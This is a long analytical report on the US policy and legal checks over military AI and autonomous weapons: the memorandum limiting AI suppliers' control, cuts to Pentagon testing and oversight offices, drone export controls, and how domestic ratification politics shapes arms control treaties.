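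For Claude Gov, the rule would have changed little technically, because Anthropic already had no way to switch the model off. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the rule, because safety software that the company controls might block a request. According to the White House's summary of the memorandum, the rule forbids companies to disable or alter a system "without prior approval", which suggests that a supplier could keep a filter the government had agreed to.

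It is less clear whether a purely contractual ban gives a company the "capability to prevent use". The ban cannot stop a program from running, but the supplier could sue to enforce it or refuse to deliver the next model.

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. "Repeatedly" suggests that one refusal is not enough, but the memorandum sets no number. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency can terminate a contract for default if the supplier fails to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

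An agency head can grant a waiver of up to one year if the relationship is necessary for national security, for example to run tests or share intelligence about threats. The agency must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public. A waiver would let an agency keep using a product while it looks for a replacement. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy models from several suppliers, which would reduce each supplier's bargaining power.

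The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to write these policies into their contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The policies include a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this does not address Amodei's worry about surveillance that is lawful today. The privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

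### Should a company be able to say no?

The first argument against letting suppliers set limits is that this is undemocratic, because voters can remove a president or a senator but have no say over who runs an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own limits, an officer using software from four companies would also have to follow four private codes. One company might refuse to support autonomous weapons and another the defence of an ally, and people who welcome the first refusal would have trouble explaining why the second was illegitimate.

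The objection is stronger when a decision is urgent. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing a missile attack may have no time to call. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over the software's lawful uses.

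One argument for private limits is that a contract allowing "any lawful use" excludes only what the law prohibits. No American statute in force bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, so a supplier that accepts this term lets the Pentagon decide much of what the contract allows. Congress may also take years to regulate a new form of surveillance, and by then the agencies may already depend on it.

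Suppliers also know things about their products that buyers may not. An engineer who knows that a crane can safely lift only ten tonnes should not approve it for twenty, even if the customer has a lawful reason to lift that much. Amodei made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If a company refuses a sale, the government can still buy from a competitor or build the software itself.

The democratic objection is convincing against a company that could switch off a weapon during a battle, or that is the only possible supplier. Neither description fits Anthropic well, because it could not interfere with a deployed model, and Hegseth told its executives that the Pentagon had many other vendors. The objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

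Even so, Anthropic's limits applied only to its own products. As long as other suppliers accept any lawful use, its refusal may deprive the Pentagon of a good model for a time, but it does not stop anyone from building an autonomous weapon. The dispute's clearest effect was to give senators a reason to propose statutory limits, which would apply whichever company made the software.

### Export licences and armed drones

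A government can also set terms as a supplier. Whether it sells weapons itself or requires its companies to get export licences, it can make the buyer promise to use the weapons only in certain ways. If the buyer breaks the promise, the seller can withhold spare parts, munitions or software updates. The officials who set these terms answer to voters in the seller's country, but not to voters in the country that has to follow them.

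American export policy on armed drones grew out of missile controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 political commitment that now has 35 members, also covers drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members agreed to a "strong presumption" against exporting anything in this class, which includes the American Reaper. For years, Britain was the only foreign buyer of armed American drones.

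| Year | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| 2015 | President Obama allows case-by-case sales of armed drones through government channels. Buyers must promise to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people |
| 2018 | President Trump lets manufacturers sell some armed drones directly to foreign governments |
| 2020 | The administration stops applying the strong presumption to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which includes the Reaper |
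| 2025 | The second Trump administration begins to review large drones as it reviews crewed aircraft, such as fighter jets |

Competition was one of the main reasons for these changes. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the threshold, and more than 30 countries have ordered it. Supporters of looser rules argued that the United States lost sales and influence by refusing to sell, and that buyers got armed drones anyway. Critics replied that if Washington relaxed its own rules, it could hardly ask other sellers to limit their exports.

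Both sides have some evidence. The old policy kept Reapers from most countries, and a Reaper carries far more than a TB2. But the policy did not stop drone warfare in the Middle East, and buyers with alternatives can reject American terms. In 2020 the Trump administration approved a $23 billion arms package for the Emirates that included up to 18 large armed drones. The Emirates suspended the talks a year later, and an Emirati official blamed "sovereign operational restrictions", among other things.

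Export licences for parts can have more effect when few companies make those parts. In 2021, Canada cancelled export permits for a camera used on Turkey's TB2 drone after finding that Azerbaijan had used the equipment in its war with Armenia. Turkey was already developing its own camera and began fitting it to the drone, so the cancellation caused difficulty but did not end production.

Promises about use are also hard to check. American officials can visit a base and count the drones, but the count does not show whom the drones attacked. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the State Department could not show it had investigated any possible misuse of American weapons by Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates in Yemen.

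Autonomy would make checking even harder, because a buyer could install software that lets the drone choose its own targets after the inspectors left. The seller could prevent this by locking the drone to approved software, but then the seller could also disable the drone through an update. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from having that power over American forces, and foreign armies have the same reason to refuse it.

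## Who checks that a government follows its own rules?

Many people can investigate whether a government follows its own rules on military technology, but few can force it to comply. In the United States, Congress can withhold money, and a court can strike down an order if it agrees to hear the case. Military lawyers, weapons testers, auditors and inspectors general mostly have to persuade someone else to act. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut or replaced the staff of several of these offices while pushing the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

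### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI will weaken all of these checks. The first "box" is secrecy. Governments hide national security decisions from their enemies, which also hides them from the public. Judges and legislators depend on the executive for information and know less about national security than it does, so they tend to defer to it, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. The second box is AI, because people often cannot tell how it reached an answer.

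Software is harder to oversee when it is both secret and hard to explain than when it is only one of these. A bank's lending software may be just as hard to explain as classified targeting software, but rejected customers can compare their cases and researchers can look for patterns of error. Nobody outside the government can do that with the targeting software. Even if a legislator with a security clearance asks an officer why the army struck a house, the officer may know only that the software gave the house a high score.

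In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) writes that this will make it hard for government lawyers to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. It may also keep legislators from learning that AI contributed to a mistaken strike or an intelligence report, so they would not know which incidents to investigate.

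Martin Lederman of Georgetown University questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret methods that intelligence agencies already use. An experienced analyst's hunch is also hard to explain. In one respect software is easier to check, because an investigator can rerun it on the same data, which is impossible with a person's memory. This works only if the military has kept the data and the exact version of the software and lets the investigator use them.

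### Lawyers and civilian-harm staff

Military lawyers review weapons and advise commanders on attacks, but a commander can reject the advice. US law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent advice of each service's top lawyer, but an administration can still replace those lawyers. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks". Their successors may give the same advice, but they know their predecessors were removed.

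Later that year, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the command responsible for Latin America had questioned the legality of American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. More senior officials disagreed, and the strikes continued.

Civilian-harm specialists have even less formal power, but they supply evidence that other overseers need. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The country's top general had called the strike "righteous", but the Pentagon admitted the mistake after the *New York Times* reconstructed the attack. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law, and nobody was punished. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to hire staff who would help commanders predict, record and investigate civilian harm. The plan also included a research centre, which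 Congress wrote into law.

In March 2025 newspapers reported that the Pentagon intended to close the offices doing this work. The Pentagon cannot lawfully abolish the centre without Congress, but it can leave the centre with very few staff. That would also weaken oversight of AI, because someone has to find out who died in the strikes a targeting tool suggested to learn how often the tool is wrong.

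### The weapons testers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, after soldiers' M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The office's director approves the test plans for major weapons, and the Pentagon may not begin full production until the tests are complete and the director has reported the results to Congress. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon that performs badly, because the director has no veto.

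Hegseth cut the office in May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cut by saying that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that the cut might speed up delivery, but warned that the Pentagon would lose an independent check.

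The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has since measured the effects. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up as follows:

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes overseen | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |

Staff losses were one of several reasons for the shorter list of programmes. GAO (2026) also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, and for about two months its staff could not access the central store of test data that a contractor managed.

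The office oversees few of the weapons the military buys through a fast-track procedure that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024 it received $10.6 million to watch more of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) points out that GAO noted a concern that the services might use fast-track programmes to avoid operational testing. The letter also complains that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

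The 2026 defense act orders the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the administration's next budget request included the two-thirds cut that the Arms Control Association reported.

### What the public knows about senior reviews

There is no public record of a weapon that senior officials approved or refused in a review under Directive 3000.09. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed such a review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In 2022 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of emerging technology policy, confirmed that no part of the Department had yet triggered the full process (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*).

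This could mean that the directive deterred the services from proposing such weapons, that they did not want any, or that everything they built qualified for an exemption. The public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The Pentagon has disclosed less since it rewrote the directive in 2023. It declines to discuss the review of any particular weapon, though one official told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that reviews under the new edition had started. Congress should know more, because the Pentagon must send it yearly reports on these weapons until the end of 2029. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the 2026 defence act now also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver of a senior review. A deputy secretary can still keep a waiver from the public.

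### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO can demand records, interview officials and publish its findings, but it cannot order the Pentagon to change anything. In October 2026 it reported on the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

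GAO also found that the council coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities. The auditors then asked ten parts of the Department about one AI system each. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten systems out of 378 are too few to generalise from, but such uncertainty about monitoring among the people responsible for a system is worrying.

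The Pentagon's chief AI officer, who oversees the programme, also lost rank in August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. That under secretary is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations. Audits sometimes lead to changes. For example, GAO closed an earlier recommendation on AI strategy after the Pentagon published a fuller strategy in November 2023. But eight months after receiving GAO's 13 recommendations on weapons testing, the Pentagon had carried out none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter. In the October report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to adopt GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

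The Pentagon shows that an institution can go decades without passing an audit. GAO (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon has never received a clean opinion on its financial statements, despite thousands of findings over 30 years. *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* (Sampson, 2026) reports that it failed again in November, for the ninth year in a row.

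Secrecy also delays the release of audit findings to the public. GAO gave Congress a classified report on the Navy's autonomous vessels in March 2025, but the public did not get a summary until June 2026. By law, Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether the Ministry of Defence spends its money well, but it may not question the merits of a policy.

An inspector general inside the US Defense Department can subpoena documents. The defense secretary can halt an investigation that touches on war plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without doing so. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

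The office kept working. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had created a risk to American forces by sending details of a planned strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app, but he kept his post after the report.

### Congress

Congress has the strongest powers of any overseer, but a majority has to want to use them. The 2026 defence act, for instance, withheld part of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

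Individual members can do much less. The August 2026 letter about the testing office contained 26 questions and a two-week deadline, but such letters have no legal force. Normally only a committee or its chair can issue a subpoena, so members of the minority party usually cannot.

Legislators can use hearings to get officials to admit problems with the rules. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the rules to see if they were keeping up. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the framework "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But Michael wanted rules that change more often to match threats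 and technology, which would not necessarily be stricter.

Deeks also doubts that Congress will try very hard, because both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China. Even a diligent committee depends on what the executive tells it. For example, how soon officials notify legislators of cyber operations depends partly on the officials' own estimate of the risk.

### Why courts rarely rule on weapons

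An American court will hear a case only if the person bringing it has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that the court could remedy. A citizen who thinks the Pentagon is breaking Directive 3000.09 has no such injury. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because the government had directly harmed the company's business. Most people a military AI system might harm are foreigners abroad, who are unlikely to learn which software the attackers used.

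Judges also defer to the elected branches on military questions. In 2017 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether a drone strike that killed two Yemeni men was lawful, because it considered this a decision for the president and Congress. One of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed that precedent required this result but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke".

The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and sometimes to dismiss the whole case. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The widows wanted the accident report, but the court, without reading it, let the Air Force withhold it. The report, which became public decades later, described problems with the aircraft's maintenance and contained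 little about the secret equipment.

Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who worked in Syria, faced two of these obstacles. He survived several air strikes and sued in 2017, believing the United States had put him on a list of people to kill. A judge let the case proceed in 2018, then dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked state secrets. In 2021 an appeals court held that Kareem should not have been able to sue at all, because he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. The government had refused to release the records that could have shown this.

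Courts elsewhere sometimes go further, especially on exports. In February 2024, in a case brought by human rights groups, a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop sending parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision whether to stop the exports belonged to the government, but it ordered ministers to reassess the export licence.

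### Allies, companies and the press

An ally can refuse to share intelligence or lend a base. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence on suspected drug boats because it considered US strikes on the boats illegal. This kept Britain out of the strikes, but they continued. Deeks counts allies and technology companies among the "nontraditional" checks on the executive, though she has become more pessimistic about the companies since she began her book.

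Reporters cannot compel anyone to answer them, but their work has started some of the most consequential inquiries. The Kabul investigation forced an admission, and interviews with Israeli officers made the army account for its use of Lavender. Reporting at the Pentagon has become harder since October 2025, when most major news organisations gave up their passes because they would not accept new restrictions on reporting.

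Sources take much greater risks. American law protects military personnel who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but generally not those who give classified documents to a journalist. In 2021 a court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about drone strikes.

### Would Deeks's remedies work?

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute that restricts high-risk AI in national security and bans it from nuclear command and control. The executive would have to report on its use of AI and notify Congress of certain decisions. It already reports covert action and risky cyber operations. A joint committee on AI would receive the information. Deeks also proposes an independent board of experts and "radical transparency" from the executive about how it intends to use AI.

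The duty to notify is the hardest part to design. Its model is the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. Sending troops is a single event with a date, but Patel points out that a system supporting commanders may run continuously. If it suggests 300 targets a day, a notice for each would overwhelm the committee, while one notice in the first week would reveal nothing about what happened afterwards. Congress could instead require notice when the military first uses a system in combat, gives it a new kind of target, or finds that it contributed to civilian deaths. The last requirement would again depend on someone investigating the deaths.

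Public disclosures could easily become boilerplate. Deeks cites Directive 3000.09 as a good example of openness, but Patel objects that it leaves its standard of human judgment undefined. Patel would add more specific disclosures, such as unclassified summaries of the yearly inventories of high-impact AI that Biden's 2024 memorandum required. Trump has since rescinded that memorandum, which supports Deeks's preference for a statute.

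Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified information, as a possible model for an oversight board. But in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, which left it without the quorum it needed to make official decisions.

Patel also wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices and have their staff answer directly to congressional committees. A fixed number of posts would be harder to evade than the 2026 act's requirement of "sufficient" funds for the testing office, because anyone can count posts. Congress would still have to act when the Pentagon left posts empty.

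The current administration prefers to keep control inside the executive, and NSPM-11 has agencies build their own testing capacity. Horowitz, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with the emphasis on human responsibility but argues that it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. He doubts that many people trust this White House to do so.

### Treaties have weak enforcement too

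Few arms control treaties have a strong court or their own inspectors, so it would be unfair to hold these national checks to that standard. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme. The Council rejected Russia's request for an inquiry, with only Russia and China in favour.

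The Chemical Weapons Convention has professional inspectors, and any party can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but none is known to have done so. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority in some form. When it ruled against the United States in 1986 for mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels, the US government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

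As with weapons reviews, national overseers can usually see more than a foreign inspector. But a government can dismiss its own inspector general and shrink its testing office, and it has no such power over another state. A treaty partner that suspects cheating can protest, impose sanctions or stop complying itself. The United States stopped complying with a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, when it withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it, and the treaty collapsed.

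The American checks described here have weakened, but they still produce public audits, court rulings and hostile questions. In China and Russia, legislators, judges and reporters have little freedom to challenge the armed forces. So even a weakly enforced treaty could give outsiders a right to demand answers from those governments, which nobody inside either country can safely do.

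## How do domestic law and politics shape the treaties a state will accept?

A government can join a treaty only if those who can block it at home allow it. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can defeat a treaty. Presidents have therefore promised weapons spending to win votes, accepted conditions that weaken inspections, or avoided treaties. Domestic politics also affects the talks on autonomous weapons. American diplomats have defended wording the Pentagon already uses, and some parliaments have pushed their governments towards a ban.

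### Two negotiations at once

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) compared diplomacy to a game played at two tables. A leader faces foreign governments at one table and legislators, government departments, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at the other. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs, with or without a formal vote. A country's "win-set" is the range of deals that would get this approval, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

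Suppose states A and B are negotiating a limit on how long an autonomous drone may search for targets. A wants a long limit and B wants a short one. B's parliament will approve any limit up to 40 minutes. The limits A can accept depend on how many of its legislators have to agree.

| Votes needed in A | Shortest limit A will approve | Limits that both will approve |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 20 minutes | 20 to 40 minutes |
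| Two-thirds | 30 minutes | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Unanimity | 45 minutes | None |

If A needs only a majority, B can push for 20 minutes. If A needs two-thirds, its negotiator can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything below 30, so B must accept at least 30 or lose the treaty. If A needs unanimity, the talks fail, even though majorities in both countries would have accepted 30 minutes.

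American negotiators used the need for Senate approval as leverage in the 1970s, when they repeatedly warned Panama that a new canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. By contrast, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements on the Falklands before the war, but one government or the other rejected each of them.

A narrow win-set also makes other countries warier, because a negotiator may promise something in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection". This can happen even where approval does not depend on a democratic vote. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Generals in Russia or China may limit their diplomats just as much today, but foreigners cannot gauge the generals' support in advance by counting votes.

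Disagreement within a country sometimes helps its government reach an international agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to lift controls on its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to win the argument.

### What American law requires

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and a statute prevents presidents from avoiding that vote simply by calling an arms agreement something else. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code forbids action under any act of Congress that would oblige the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes a further law. The original 1961 version covered any limit on forces or armaments, and Congress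 added "militarily significant" in 1994.

A president can instead seek approval through an ordinary law, which needs a majority in both houses. President Nixon did this in 1972 for a five-year limit on missile launchers, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and the House by 329 to 7 (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, *The Ratification Premium*, 2018). The Justice Department has concluded that Congress can also authorise a president to change the country's obligations under an existing arms control treaty. In practice this route is only slightly easier, because a minority in the Senate can block most bills that lack 60 votes, and the bill must also pass the House.

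The statute does not define "militarily significant". A president might argue that an agreement repeating the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons limits nothing important and so needs no vote. The statute also covers only agreements that "obligate" the United States, and a political commitment is not legally binding. This is probably one reason Washington chose that form for its 2023 declaration on military AI.

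The president can restrict American forces by directive, without a vote. A limit that 34 senators would reject in a treaty can therefore still become national policy. Obama and Biden each adopted many of the Mine Ban Treaty's restrictions this way.

A US president may also be able to leave a treaty without Congress. In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that the president alone decides on withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*. That opinion does not bind Congress, which has since passed a law against leaving NATO without its approval.

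### Chemical weapons: approval with 28 conditions

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until April 1997. Supporters had postponed a vote in September 1996 because they were not sure they could win it. The final vote was 74 to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2003 report *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The resolution came to the floor with 33 conditions, 28 of which the White House and the Senate had agreed on. Senators voted down the other five, which would have stopped the president from ratifying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

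Several of the conditions and the law that followed limited what international inspectors could do in the United States:

- If a site's owner refuses entry, inspectors need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant for a "challenge" inspection requested by another country.
- No one may send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.
- The president may refuse an inspection that "may cause a threat" to national security.

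The warrant requirement has a constitutional basis. The treaty covers private chemical plants as well as government sites, and the Fourth Amendment protects the plants' owners from unreasonable searches. The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to defend, because the treaty contains no such exception. The Congressional Research Service reported that critics feared other countries would copy this power. No president is known to have used it.

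The U.S. Senate (1997) was much stricter about other countries' compliance. It declared in its resolution that the treaty served American interests "only if all State Parties are in strict compliance", measured by performance, not effort. It also told the president to seek a challenge inspection of any country that threatened American security by violating the treaty. Senators thus wanted extensive inspections abroad but minimal inspections at home, an arrangement that every state would like but no treaty can give to all of them.

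In the *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Clinton, 1997), President Clinton promised to carry out the Senate's conditions without giving up any presidential powers. He had little choice, because the treaty took effect four days later and he needed 67 votes in a Senate where Republicans held 55 seats.

### Biological weapons: a protocol that never reached the Senate

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the American ambassador Donald Mahley told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes, and the talks collapsed. The Bush administration argued that visits would seldom detect cheating, because a laboratory can make a vaccine and a weapon with much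 the same equipment, and that visits could expose American companies' trade secrets and the country's defences against biological weapons.

The administration also had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running classified biodefence projects, including one that built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government considered these projects defensive and therefore legal, but foreign visitors might have disagreed.

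Industry's position helps explain why the biological protocol failed and the Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded. The main American chemical trade association had helped shape the convention and lobbied senators to approve it. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected it. Drug and biotechnology companies faced no similar loss if the biological protocol failed, and they worried that a visitor could learn a valuable production process. This pattern fits Putnam's argument that the less people at home lose by having no agreement, the fewer agreements they will approve.

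AI companies are in much the same position as the drug companies were. Their models are trade secrets, and they would lose little if talks on inspecting military software broke down.

### The test ban: signed and then defeated

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Bower (2008) calls the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. Among the senators who voted for or against, every Democrat supported the treaty, but only 7 percent of Republicans did.

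Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and that scientists could keep American warheads reliable for decades without testing them. Party tactics also mattered, as Republican leaders left the treaty in committee for two years and then scheduled a vote with less than two weeks' notice. Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but a few opponents insisted on going ahead. A later vote might also have failed, but the administration would have had time to bargain.

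The United States had stopped testing in 1992 under its own policy, and it kept to that moratorium after the vote. This may have made the treaty easier to reject, because senators could vote no without causing tests to resume immediately, and they kept the option of testing later. A national rule can therefore reduce support for a treaty by providing some of its benefit in advance.

But the moratorium could not have the same effect abroad as ratifying the treaty. The test ban takes effect only when 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying that it was matching the American position.

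### New START: approval at a price

New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. President Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for the Senate to approve it. His administration focused on Senator Jon Kyl, whose judgement on nuclear weapons other Republicans trusted, and contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. After Republicans gained seats in that November's elections, he raised the figure to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl opposed the treaty anyway, but another Republican, Bob Corker, supported it, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

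The treaty's terms alone do not explain the Senate's demands. In 2002 President George W. Bush signed a similar treaty with Russia, with a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. Its compliance checks were weaker, but the Senate approved it unanimously and demanded no new weapons in return. Part of the difference is that relations with Russia had worsened by 2010, after it invaded Georgia. Obama's reputation accounts for another part. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that someone who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator.

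New START expired in February 2026, but the modernisation programme continues. Some of the programme's spending would have happened without the treaty, since Obama accepted that the arsenal needed work, but the promise to modernise made that spending harder to cut.

### Why a dove pays more than a hawk

Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical model of a president, the senator whose vote decides the outcome, and an expert senator whose support can persuade the others. Each politician values military strength according to this formula:

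U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to its armed forces, and *f* is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what remains for civilian use, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival. *g* is how much the politician cares about that benefit, and is higher for hawks than for doves.

Suppose the country spends 35 percent of its resources on its forces, its rival spends 25 percent, and a treaty would require each to cut its share by five percentage points. These invented figures, with *g* = 1 for a dove and *g* = 2 for a hawk, give the following values.

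| | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Hawk | 1.82 | 1.90 | 1.79 |

A hawkish president gains from an arms control treaty only if the rival complies, while a dovish president gains even if it doesn't, because a dove wants to spend less on weapons anyway. Since the president has better intelligence than senators do, they can infer from a hawk's signature that the president expects the rival to comply, but they can infer much less from a dove's.

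A dove can overcome this distrust by winning over an expert senator who is more hawkish than most. That senator will want something in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still evidence that the treaty is safe, even if everyone knows what the senator got for it, because the senator would demand more to support an unsafe one. Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions a "ratification premium".

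The other pair of cases comes from the Cold War. Nixon had little trouble with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements in 1972, and the concessions he made to the military were mostly things he already wanted. Carter signed the next treaty in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, demanded that the defence budget grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, instead of the 3 percent Carter had planned. In December Carter offered around 4 percent. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification.

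These cases fit the theory but cannot prove it, because both hawks were Republicans and both doves were Democrats. The study acknowledges that it is hard to tell a senator who fears a treaty from one who wants to deny the other party a success.

### Testing the idea on voters

Mattes and Weeks (2018) used an experiment to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effects of party and events. In spring 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. The experiment randomly varied whether the president was a hawk or a dove and a Republican or a Democrat. In half of the stories, the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

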